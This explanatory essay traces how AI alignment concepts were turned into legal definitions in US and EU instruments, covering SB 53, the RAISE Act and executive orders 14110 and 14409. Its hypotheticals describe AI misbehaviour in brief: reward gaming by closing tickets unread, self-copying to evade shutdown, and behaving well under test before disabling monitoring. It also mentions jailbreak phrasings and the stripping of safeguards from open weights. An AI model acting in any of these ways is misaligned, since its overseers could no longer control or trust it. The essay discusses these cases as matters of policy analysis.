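# How AI alignment concepts became legal categories

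## What alignment researchers worry about, and what a legal definition has to do

AI alignment means that an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursues what its developers or users intend. The term also refers to the research field that tries to achieve this. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have turned several of the field's worries into law, mostly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The drafters mostly replaced the researchers' terms with "dual-use foundation models", "critical harm", "catastrophic risk" and "systemic risk". These terms trigger duties such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident.

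Researchers can leave a term loosely defined for as long as they find it useful, but a legal term has to be definite enough to determine whether a particular company owes a duty on a particular day and whether it has broken that duty. This explains much of the difference between the two vocabularies.

### The research vocabulary

Alignment remains an unsolved problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on companies that delegate AI research to AI agents, says that developers do not yet have a clear method for training models that reliably pursue the goals and take the actions the developers intend. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Suppose a company trains a model to settle customer complaints and scores it by the number of tickets it closes. If the model learns to close tickets without reading them, it is misaligned even if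 it scores well.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes an early version of a leading chatbot telling a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Nobody had intended such output, and the report classes it as misalignment but leaves open whether episodes like this foreshadow anything worse. Under its definition, the intentions that count may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Researchers can work with a definition that varies in this way, but a statute has to specify whose intentions count, because these groups want different things from the same model.

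Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. An example would be an agent that runs a firm's servers, copies itself to outside machines and keeps working after the engineers switch off the original. Some experts call loss of control implausible and others think it likely enough to worry about, according to a summary of the same survey by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Experts also disagree about what the phrase means. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that existing work often never explains what control is, and adds that people could lose control through disruption alone, without any machine gaining it.

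Misalignment and loss of control often appear together in the literature, but a misaligned system may still be controllable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats perfect alignment with the developer as sufficient for control but not necessary, because strong enough safeguards might contain a misaligned system. Whether any safeguards would be strong enough for a highly capable system is in dispute. The same paper points out that a model aligned with its developer may refuse a user's instructions, so more control for the developer can mean less for the user. The distinction between misalignment and loss of control is useful to a legislature, which can regulate the safeguards around a model without regulating the model's aims.

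That paper also distinguishes a system's capabilities, what it is able to do, from its propensities, what it is inclined to do. A dangerous capability is an ability to cause severe harm, or to help a person cause it, whatever the system's aims. One example is skill at finding unknown flaws in software, which both a hospital's security team and an extortionist could use. Scheming involves propensity as well as capability. An AI system schemes when it hides its aims or behaviour from its developers in order to pursue those aims. For example, a model might recognise a safety test, behave well until the test ends, and then disable the monitoring.

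Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. An engineered virus that killed a million people would be a catastrophe, but it would fall far short of that threshold.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual work, so the same system could do bookkeeping and plan laboratory work. Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field, including law and mathematics. Researchers have no agreed test for either.

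Alignment is only part of a wider literature on AI risk. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* lists misalignment risks alongside structural risks and misuse risks, where a person uses a system to do harm. The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters because drafters have tended to put both under a single legal term. In California, a person asking a model for help with a nerve agent and a model evading its developer's control can both count as a "catastrophic risk", even though they pose very different research problems.

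### The three jobs of a legal definition

A legal definition can determine whom a law covers, what event or risk triggers a duty, and what the covered company must do. *California SB 53* (2025), the first American state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, uses separate terms for each of these purposes.

The definitions first determine whom the law covers. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A company with a model above the computing threshold and revenue of $300 million must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model and must report serious incidents, but it does not have to write the longer safety plan required of large developers.

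SB 53 uses two terms to trigger developers' duties, "catastrophic risk" for events that may happen and "critical safety incident" for events that have happened. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it assesses and handles catastrophic risk. Any frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

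Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it reaches a threshold of deaths, injuries or property damage *and* arises from a listed type of incident. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, puts the threshold and the incident types in one list of four items joined by "or". Read literally, that list would, contrary to the statute, make every model that might evade a user's control a catastrophic risk, even if nobody could come to harm.

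Legislatures can also attach different duties to the same defined risk. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a trade-press account of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, compares three state laws with similar aims. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California, while Illinois also requires independent audits.

### What a definition has to withstand

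Fair notice means that people can tell in advance whether a law applies to them. In the United States the Constitution requires it, and courts can refuse to enforce a penal law so vague that people have to guess at its meaning. It is also a political demand. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the RAISE Act, as first passed, imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports a related worry from Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, that states will define AI products differently and leave developers unsure of their legal position.

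An authority must also be able to prove that a case falls under the legal definition. It can establish revenue from company accounts and computing use from bills and logs, but a model's aims leave no such record. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes current tests as increasingly unable to distinguish a misaligned agent from an aligned one. If specialists with full access to a model struggle to make that distinction, a regulator will find it even harder to prove in a legal case.

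A legal definition must also be administrable, meaning that an agency with ordinary staff can apply it without running a research programme. The coverage test in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, is largely an attempt at this. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), training must cost over $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the prior year. An official could check most of this with a price list and a set of accounts.

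A legal definition also has to be durable, meaning that it keeps fitting its target as the technology changes. Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider the demands just described, namely whether a person can know before training or deploying a model that the law will apply, how complicated the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

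The review extends only to the terms that determine what the law covers, so "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" stay as they are unless the legislature changes them on its own initiative. The department can only recommend changes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts let the state's Attorney General change the definitions directly, but the final version dropped that power.

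The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), another House bill, would let a Commerce Department official raise, but not lower, the computing and money thresholds by regulation, after considering factors such as advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms allow a developer to reach a given level of ability with less computing, so a dangerous model might eventually appear below the computing threshold, and the official could not lower the threshold to cover it.

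These demands conflict. A numerical threshold gives clear notice and is easy to prove, but it goes out of date quickly. A definition based on what a model can do may last longer, but it leaves developers and officials to argue over test results. US Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, is an extreme example of the second approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order does not define its central term, "covered frontier model", and instead directs agencies to develop a classified test of cyber capability. If penalties depended on that test, companies would lack fair notice of which models were covered. The gap is easier to tolerate because the order asks companies only for voluntary cooperation.

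### Operative text, recitals and soft law

The legal effect of a phrase depends partly on where it appears in a document. Operative text is the binding part, made up of the articles or sections that create duties and penalties. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They give the reasons for the law and guide courts in reading it, but they cannot create a duty by themselves. The EU AI Act has 180 recitals and 113 articles, so an idea can easily appear in a recital without appearing in any article.

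American statutes often open with legislative findings, which serve a similar purpose. SB 53's findings list loss of control among the dangers that concern the legislature, along with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. The findings don't bind companies, but the operative sections do, and they count "loss of control" as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

Soft law covers codes of practice, guidelines and similar documents that are not binding themselves but can still matter a great deal in practice. For example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company may rely on it to show that it meets binding duties under the AI Act.

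A US president uses executive orders to direct federal agencies, sometimes under powers that Congress has already granted, and a later president can revoke them without a vote. President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2023. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" by its size, its versatility and its skill at dangerous tasks. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

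### The instruments and their status

By December 2026 three American states had enacted frontier AI laws, but only California's was in effect. New York's has changed most since its passage. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the promised amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended text, on the New York State Senate's website, uses "catastrophic risk" where the bill as first passed used "critical harm". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its substantive duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

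Congress has passed no comparable statute. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, is reworking it and may advance it without the other, Jay Obernolte. Trahan released a summary of changes on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that no full text had followed ten days later. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

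| Instrument | Date | Status in December 2026 | Key term | Source for status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Not in force since 20 January 2025 | Dual-use foundation model | Congressional Research Service |
| EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | 13 June 2024 | In force since 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025 | Systemic risk | Article 113 of the Act |
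| California SB 1047 | Veto on 29 September 2024 | Never became law | Critical harm | Future of Privacy Forum |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risk | The Paypers |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic risk (at first, critical harm) | National Law Review |
| US Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | In force; voluntary for companies | Covered frontier model | Congressional Research Service |
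| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | Catastrophic risk | Greenberg Traurig |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | 23 July 2026 | Pending in House committee; revision under way | Catastrophic risk | LegiScan and Lau and colleagues |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | 23 July 2026 | Pending in House committee | Covered incident | Broadband Breakfast |

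### Four questions for a legal term

Four questions help trace how a research idea changes when it is written into one of these instruments. What does the legal term cover that the idea did not? What parts of the idea does it leave out? Can anyone prove that a given case falls under it? Will it still fit once the technology has changed?

A law that forbade companies to release a misaligned model, using the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, would cover the chatbot that threatened its user. It would also cover a translation model that unintentionally drops commas, since that too conflicts with what its developers wanted. If the law judged models by the user's intentions, it would miss a model that faithfully helps a poisoner, and if it used the developer's intentions, it would miss a model that does what a malicious developer wants. Misalignment would be hardest to prove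 in the cases that worry researchers most, where a model conceals what it is pursuing. The law would hold up fairly well over time, because it mentions no technique or quantity that progress could overtake.

An auditor with the training records can check whether a model crossed a threshold of 10^26 training operations, and a developer can plan around the threshold before spending anything. But the threshold doesn't measure what the model does, and a model just under it may be more dangerous than one well above it.

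## Who supplied the wording of the laws

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested 10^26 operations as a first filter for deciding which models to regulate. It was published in July 2023, before the figure appeared in any statute or executive order. Several of the paper's phrases also appear in later legal texts. Shared phrases can show that two texts are related, but drafts, testimony, committee records or statements by the people involved are needed to establish who brought the wording from one to the other.

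### The 2023 proposal

The paper has 24 authors. Some worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, others at universities and research bodies such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, and two at the law firm Akin Gump. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defines frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models" that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is one trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The definition excludes narrow systems, even very dangerous ones. It leaves out a program built to search for toxic molecules, for example, partly because the maker's intentions are plain and more targeted rules can cover such programs.

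The word "could" matters because many of the proposed duties, such as assessing a model's risks before training, would apply before anyone knew the model's capabilities. A definition limited to models with proven dangerous capabilities would take effect too late.

"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) avoids the term "general-purpose AI" because, according to a footnote, the draft EU AI Act and other legislation already used it and a second meaning would cause confusion. The paper instead uses "frontier AI" for a narrower class of models with relatively advanced and novel capabilities.

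The paper's list of dangerous capabilities includes "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The footnote to that item cites the alignment literature, including Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. It thus uses works about the goals a machine might pursue, and whether humanity would survive them, to support an item on a list of threats to public safety. Researchers had themselves recast this alignment concern as a public safety concern before any legislature took up the phrase. The paper recommends "state-of-the-art alignment techniques" as a possible future safety standard, but the definition doesn't depend on whether a model is aligned.

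Anderljung and colleagues concede that their definition is too imprecise for regulation. In an appendix, they say developers should be able to tell before training whether the rules will apply, which counts against any definition that relies on tests of the finished model. The same consideration appears in SB 53's annual review of its definitions. They suggest, as one option, exempting every model below 10^26 operations, an amount of computing they estimated would cost about $100 million or more. They also suggest lowering the threshold by formula as algorithms improve, much as some dollar amounts in American law rise with inflation.

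Some of the authors preferred instead to define frontier development by its aim of producing novel and broad capabilities, so that a regulator would not first have to judge whether a model was dangerous.

### The same phrases in later texts

The Biden administration issued *Executive Order 14110* (2023) less than four months after the paper, and California's SB 53 came two years after the paper. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes the bill as it stood that July. The table compares the three texts.

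| Subject | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Biden administration, October 2023 | SB 53, draft of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | "highly capable foundation models" | "dual-use foundation model" | "foundation model" |
| Weapons | "Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons" | Making it much easier for "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons of four kinds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of the same four kinds of weapon |
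| Cyberattacks | "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" | "powerful offensive cyber operations" | "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack" |
| Control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" | "Evade the control of its large developer or user" |
| Disinformation | "highly persuasive, individually tailored, multi-modal disinformation" | Not among the listed examples | Not listed |

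The two earlier versions of the phrase about control are so similar, and the wording is so unusual, that two drafters are unlikely to have written it independently. The order adds "or oversight" and changes "and" to "or", so deception alone is enough. The order names no source for its definition. Someone at the White House may have copied the phrase from the paper, but both texts may also draw on an earlier document, or the same person may have advised on both.

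The overlap on weapons and cyberattacks is weaker evidence. By 2023, people in security policy commonly worried about non-experts making pathogens and software finding security flaws, and anyone writing about these risks would have used similar words.

SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, the same figures as in the paper. But that much computing cost roughly $100 million, so a drafter who adopted the first figure could have worked out the second without taking it from the paper.

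The July draft of SB 53 regulated "large developers" of "foundation models" and used the paper's phrase "dangerous capability" as a defined term. The version that became law in September dropped that phrase but adopted the paper's word "frontier", regulating "frontier developers" and "frontier models". The idea of a model that evades control stayed in the text throughout.

### RAND's part in Executive Order 14110

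RAND is a nonprofit research organisation that has advised the US government for decades. On 19 September 2023, six weeks before President Biden signed the order, its senior information scientist Jeff Alstott, a former White House official, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, recommended six measures:

- reporting of large computing clusters to the government, with security requirements and checks on customers who run very large computations
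- security rules to prevent theft or leaks of powerful models, perhaps starting at 10^26 operations
- independent assessment of frontier models before, during and after training
- a safe harbour in which companies and agencies could share safety problems
- identity checks on customers for gene synthesis
- screening of synthesised genetic material for dangerous sequences

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order. Senator Ted Cruz discussed the report in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to the letter, Matheny had acknowledged days before the signing that RAND helped with the drafting. A RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions, but Politico, as Cruz relays it, reported that Alstott and other RAND staff supplied "substantial"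 written drafts, especially for section 4.

Both sides therefore agree that RAND contributed, but they dispute how much. Only the drafts could show which sentences RAND wrote. Politico's claim mainly concerns section 4 of the order, which contains duties for developers and tasks for agencies, but the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" is in section 3. Alstott's testimony doesn't contain the definition either. He refers to "powerful AIs", "frontier models" and "broadly capable AI systems", but never to dual-use foundation models, and he doesn't mention deception or obfuscation. His testimony and the order both use the figure of 10^26, but Anderljung and colleagues had published it two months before he testified.

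Cruz also claimed that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. It covered the same subjects but imposed weaker duties. Alstott wanted the government to require secure handling of powerful models, whereas the order, in a passage quoted by VentureBeat, required companies to document for the government whatever protective measures they had taken. Alstott also wanted independent assessors, and said that developers could be required to hold back a model found insufficiently safe. By Cruz's own description, the order required developers to submit records and safety evaluations.

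Part of section 4 may have come from the companies. Sella Nevo, who directed a RAND centre on biological and technological risks, told VentureBeat that voluntary commitments made at the White House months earlier already included the provisions on securing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. He said neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order or aware of it.

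### California's sponsors and committees

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside organisation that promotes it, and its "author" is the legislator who carries it. State Senator Scott Wiener authored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) lists the first bill's sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety had published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

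The committee's analysis reproduces that statement and opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The committee repeats these words when it describes what SB 1047 is meant to guard against. Yet the bill's definition of "critical harm" covers mass casualties and property damage and does not mention extinction. The committee recorded the link between the researchers' worry and the legal term, so readers don't have to infer it from similar wording.

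In 2018 California's lawmakers passed a resolution endorsing the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers and others had drawn up the year before. Among other things, the principles call for keeping AI under human control and recognising that its risks may be catastrophic or existential.

The committee also explained some of its wording changes. Earlier versions of SB 1047 used both "hazardous capability", meaning the capability to enable one of several listed harms, and "critical harm", which was defined only by reference to hazardous capability. The committee dropped the first term and based the duties on the risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. It also replaced an instruction that developers "refrain" from releasing dangerous models because, after consulting a dictionary, it worried that a developer could comply by trying its best not to release one.

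Wiener agreed to align some of the bill's terminology with industry standards, as long as the bill's overall effect stayed the same. The reasons given all concern clarity, loopholes and familiar usage. Drafters may also have wanted to avoid terms that sounded speculative, but the committee did not give that motive when it explained its amendments.

Opponents also influenced the text. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers could claim an exemption for harmless models only by assessing them before training, when there was nothing to test. The committee removed the exemption, but this gave developers more duties because every covered model now needed a risk assessment. The Chamber also complained that the bill's shutdown requirement would make it harder to release models openly. The committee then narrowed the requirement so that it covered modified copies only if the developer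 controlled them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that the state needed safety rules but objected to a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley.

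The group published its final report in June 2025, and the committee described SB 53 as an attempt to implement it. The amendments the committee credited to the report mostly concern developers' duties, such as disclosing capability thresholds and undergoing outside audits. The bill's list of dangers was closer to the older texts. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 too, this time with the Secure AI Project.

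### The EU's code of practice

Anderljung helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting groups, and he was a vice-chair of the one on companies' internal risk management and governance. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, chaired the group on technical safeguards. EU legislators had written "general-purpose AI model" and "systemic risk" into the AI Act before the groups began, so the experts could shape how companies met their duties but not the Act's definitions.

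### The dispute over influence

Critics see these connections as the work of a small network that wrote its concerns into law. They put Open Philanthropy at the centre of that network. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members prioritise catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023, according to VentureBeat. Lazzaro (2023) cites an earlier Politico report that Open Philanthropy was also paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

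Cruz also alleged a commercial motive, arguing that the order protected established AI companies and pointing out that Matheny was a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic.

Much of the press coverage of RAND's role goes back to the same Politico report, and some retellings make stronger claims than the version Cruz relays. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) says RAND drafted the final documents. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on new records released under freedom-of-information law. While serving in the White House, Matheny had recruited Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University centre that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. But the records concern hiring and don't bear directly on the order's definitions. The main policy the article connects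 with Buchanan is the restriction of chip exports to China, and Matheny left the White House 16 months before Biden signed the order.

RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that the organisation exists to do research and share it with policymakers. Nevo complained of Politico's "conspiratorial tone" and said the overlap arose because effective altruists were, until recently, among the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met them. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

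The California committee defended SB 1047 by arguing that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. It did not address the funding network. Its analyses record that the state Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 and SB 53 by 37 to 0. These votes show that both bills, as they stood at the time, had broad support among senators, but they don't show who first wrote a given phrase.

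As part of his case, Cruz presented the order as a way to restrict speech in the name of fighting disinformation, but disinformation is not among the three examples in the order's definition. Anderljung and colleagues had included it in their list of dangerous capabilities. If the White House worked from that list, it left out the item that would have best supported Cruz's case.

Anderljung and colleagues had themselves warned that rules informed by private-sector expertise might come to favour industry. They wanted governments to get detailed advice from academics and civil society before acting on any of the paper's proposals.

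## "Dual-use foundation model" and its successors in US executive orders

The "dual-use foundation model" was a federal legal category for less than fifteen months. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Trump ended it in January 2025 with Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". His June 2026 order uses the term "covered frontier model" instead.

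### The 2023 definition, element by element

To count as a dual-use foundation model, a model must meet all five conditions in section 3(k) of the Biden administration's order. The conditions apply to the "AI model", which the order distinguishes from the "AI system", the whole product built around it. A chatbot's content filters and account rules belong to the system.

To qualify as a dual-use foundation model, a model must first be "trained on broad data", but the order doesn't define "broad". Text from across the web is clearly broad, unlike one hospital's X-rays. A collection of every published genome is harder to classify because it covers a wide range of organisms but contains only one kind of data.

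The model also "generally uses self-supervision", a training method in which the correct answers come from the data itself rather than from human labels. For example, a developer might hide the next word of a sentence and have the model predict it. "Generally" is ambiguous when applied to a single model, since it could mean that the model learned mostly in this way or only that models of its type usually do.

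Third, the model must contain "at least tens of billions of parameters" (weights). This is the only quantity in the definition, and it is vague. A model with 70 billion parameters meets the requirement and one with 2 billion doesn't, but lawyers could argue either way about one with 12 billion. Size is also only a rough guide to ability, because developers can make a smaller model more capable by training it for longer or on better data.

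The fourth condition, that the model be "applicable across a wide range of contexts", excludes specialised tools.

The last condition is that the model must perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts to make or use weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Because "such as" introduces these examples, a model with some other dangerous skill, perhaps at manipulating financial markets, could also qualify. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

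A model meets this last condition if it "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. Without the second half, the definition would miss a model that fell just short of being dangerous but that customers could make dangerous by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small set of examples. But the order doesn't specify who must find the modification easy, or how much money and effort "easily" allows, and a change that takes a specialist an afternoon may be impossible for a hobbyist. Similarly, the weapons example covers models that "substantially" lower the barrier for non-experts, without specifying whether the comparison is with a textbook, a search engine or last year's model.

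Under section 3(k), models meet the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against the dangerous uses. If a company trains a model that can explain how to culture a pathogen, then teaches it to refuse such requests and adds a filter, the model still falls under the definition because it still has the ability. A user may find a phrasing that gets past the refusal, a thief may copy the model without the filter, and the company's own staff can switch the filter off.

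A drawback of the rule is that a company that spends heavily on safeguards gets the same classification as one that spends nothing. That is reasonable if classification only starts the scrutiny and officials then look at the safeguards, but it would be a poor basis for a ban. A developer may still avoid the classification by removing dangerous material from the training data, since a model that never learned the relevant biology lacks the dangerous ability. The dispute is then over whether someone could easily teach it that biology.

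### Where the two halves came from

The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a paper by Rishi Bommasani and many colleagues at Stanford. The paper defines foundation models as adaptable models trained on broad data, generally using self-supervision at scale. The order's odd "generally" probably comes from this definition, which the order follows closely. The paper used the word because it was describing a whole class of models, most of which learned that way.

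The Stanford term did not imply danger or require a minimum size. One of the paper's examples was BERT, a 2018 Google language model whose larger version has about 340 million parameters, far too few to meet the order's definition.

"Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service gives sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics as examples of goods covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that the US rules for such goods have long included public thresholds. An exporter could check the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer against a published figure to see whether the rules applied.

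When the order combined the two terms, it added a minimum size and a test of dangerousness to "foundation model" and removed the measurable thresholds from "dual-use." It also removed most of the connection between "dual-use" and the military, since its example about weapons concerns non-experts.

The example about evading human control doesn't fit the word "dual-use". Export controls are designed for products that a user may put to a good purpose or a bad one. When a model deceives the people supposed to control it, nobody is using it for a second purpose. The term "dual-use foundation model" therefore put a concern about misalignment into a category built for misuse. This made the concern part of national security policy, but the label did not indicate that the danger might come from the model itself.

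The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, blurred the terms further by using "foundation model" as a synonym for "dual-use foundation model" in the *Glossary* to its report on models with publicly released weights. The *Glossary* reproduces the order's definition. NTIA acknowledges that AI researchers use the plain term more broadly, including for models below the order's minimum size, and that not all foundation models have dual-use capabilities.

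NTIA gives no reason for the shorthand, but it was probably chosen for brevity. The glossary also shortens "dual-use foundation model with widely available model weights" to "open foundation model". Anyone who hasn't read the glossary will think a sentence about "open foundation models" also covers small and harmless ones, when the agency meant only large models with dangerous abilities.

### Three test cases

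Three hypothetical models show where the definition applies. The first is a biological design model with 3 billion parameters, trained on viral genomes, that proposes new genetic sequences. The second has 200 billion parameters and was trained on web text, and it translates and summarises well but is poor at chemistry and hacking. The third is a chatbot with 70 billion parameters that contains a great deal of information about weapons and refuses to discuss it, but its developer has published the weights.

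| Condition | Biological design model | Large harmless model | Open-weight chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad data | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Self-supervision | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Tens of billions of parameters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wide range of contexts | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous performance, now or after easy modification | Possibly | Unknown without testing | Yes |
| Dual-use foundation model? | No | Uncertain | Yes |

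The biological model's size alone excludes it from the definition, however dangerous it is. The danger is plausible. Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions that Stanford researchers have shown how AI-assisted design could help engineer phages, the viruses that attack bacteria. A small model that could help engineer viruses that attack people would still be too small for section 3(k). It would also mostly help people who already have a laboratory and training, whereas the order's example concerns non-experts. Elsewhere, the order partly compensated for this by setting a lower computing threshold for reporting models trained mainly on biological sequences.

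Whether the definition covers a large harmless model depends on the phrase "easily modified". To find out, someone would have to fine-tune the model on dangerous material and see how much it learned, because the developer can't settle the question by testing the unmodified model. Even then, a failed attempt might only mean that the testers lacked skill. The general ability that makes the model useful also makes it easier to retrain, so on a strict reading the definition might cover nearly every large general-purpose model, and NTIA's shorthand would be almost accurate.

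The definition handles the open-weight chatbot best, because refusals don't exempt a model and anyone who downloads the weights can try to train them away. NTIA observes in a glossary note that people can remove "superficial safeguards" from open models and run them with more permissions than the developer intended. The definition puts this chatbot in the same category as a closed model with the same abilities, even though a developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall published weights. Any difference in treatment would have to come from the duties attached to the category.

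### "Covered frontier model" in Executive Order 14409

The 2026 order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in the Federal Register, gave several departments and agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model meets that threshold and must consult the National Cyber Director and other officials.

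"Such a determination" could refer to setting the threshold, to judging a particular model against it, or to both. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, interprets the order as giving the NSA a part in setting the standard and the final say on which models meet it.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that the government and the developer choose together for early access. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

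The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the order to Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills. That origin would explain why the order's test keeps only cyberattacks from the three dangers in Biden's definition. A model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent would not be a covered frontier model unless it could also hack.

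In other ways the new category could be broader. The order does not mention training data, a minimum size or a range of uses, so on its wording a small specialised hacking tool could qualify. The word "frontier" adds no further requirement. The idea behind "dual-use" remains, though the phrase does not. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as treating advanced models much like the goods on the Wassenaar list.

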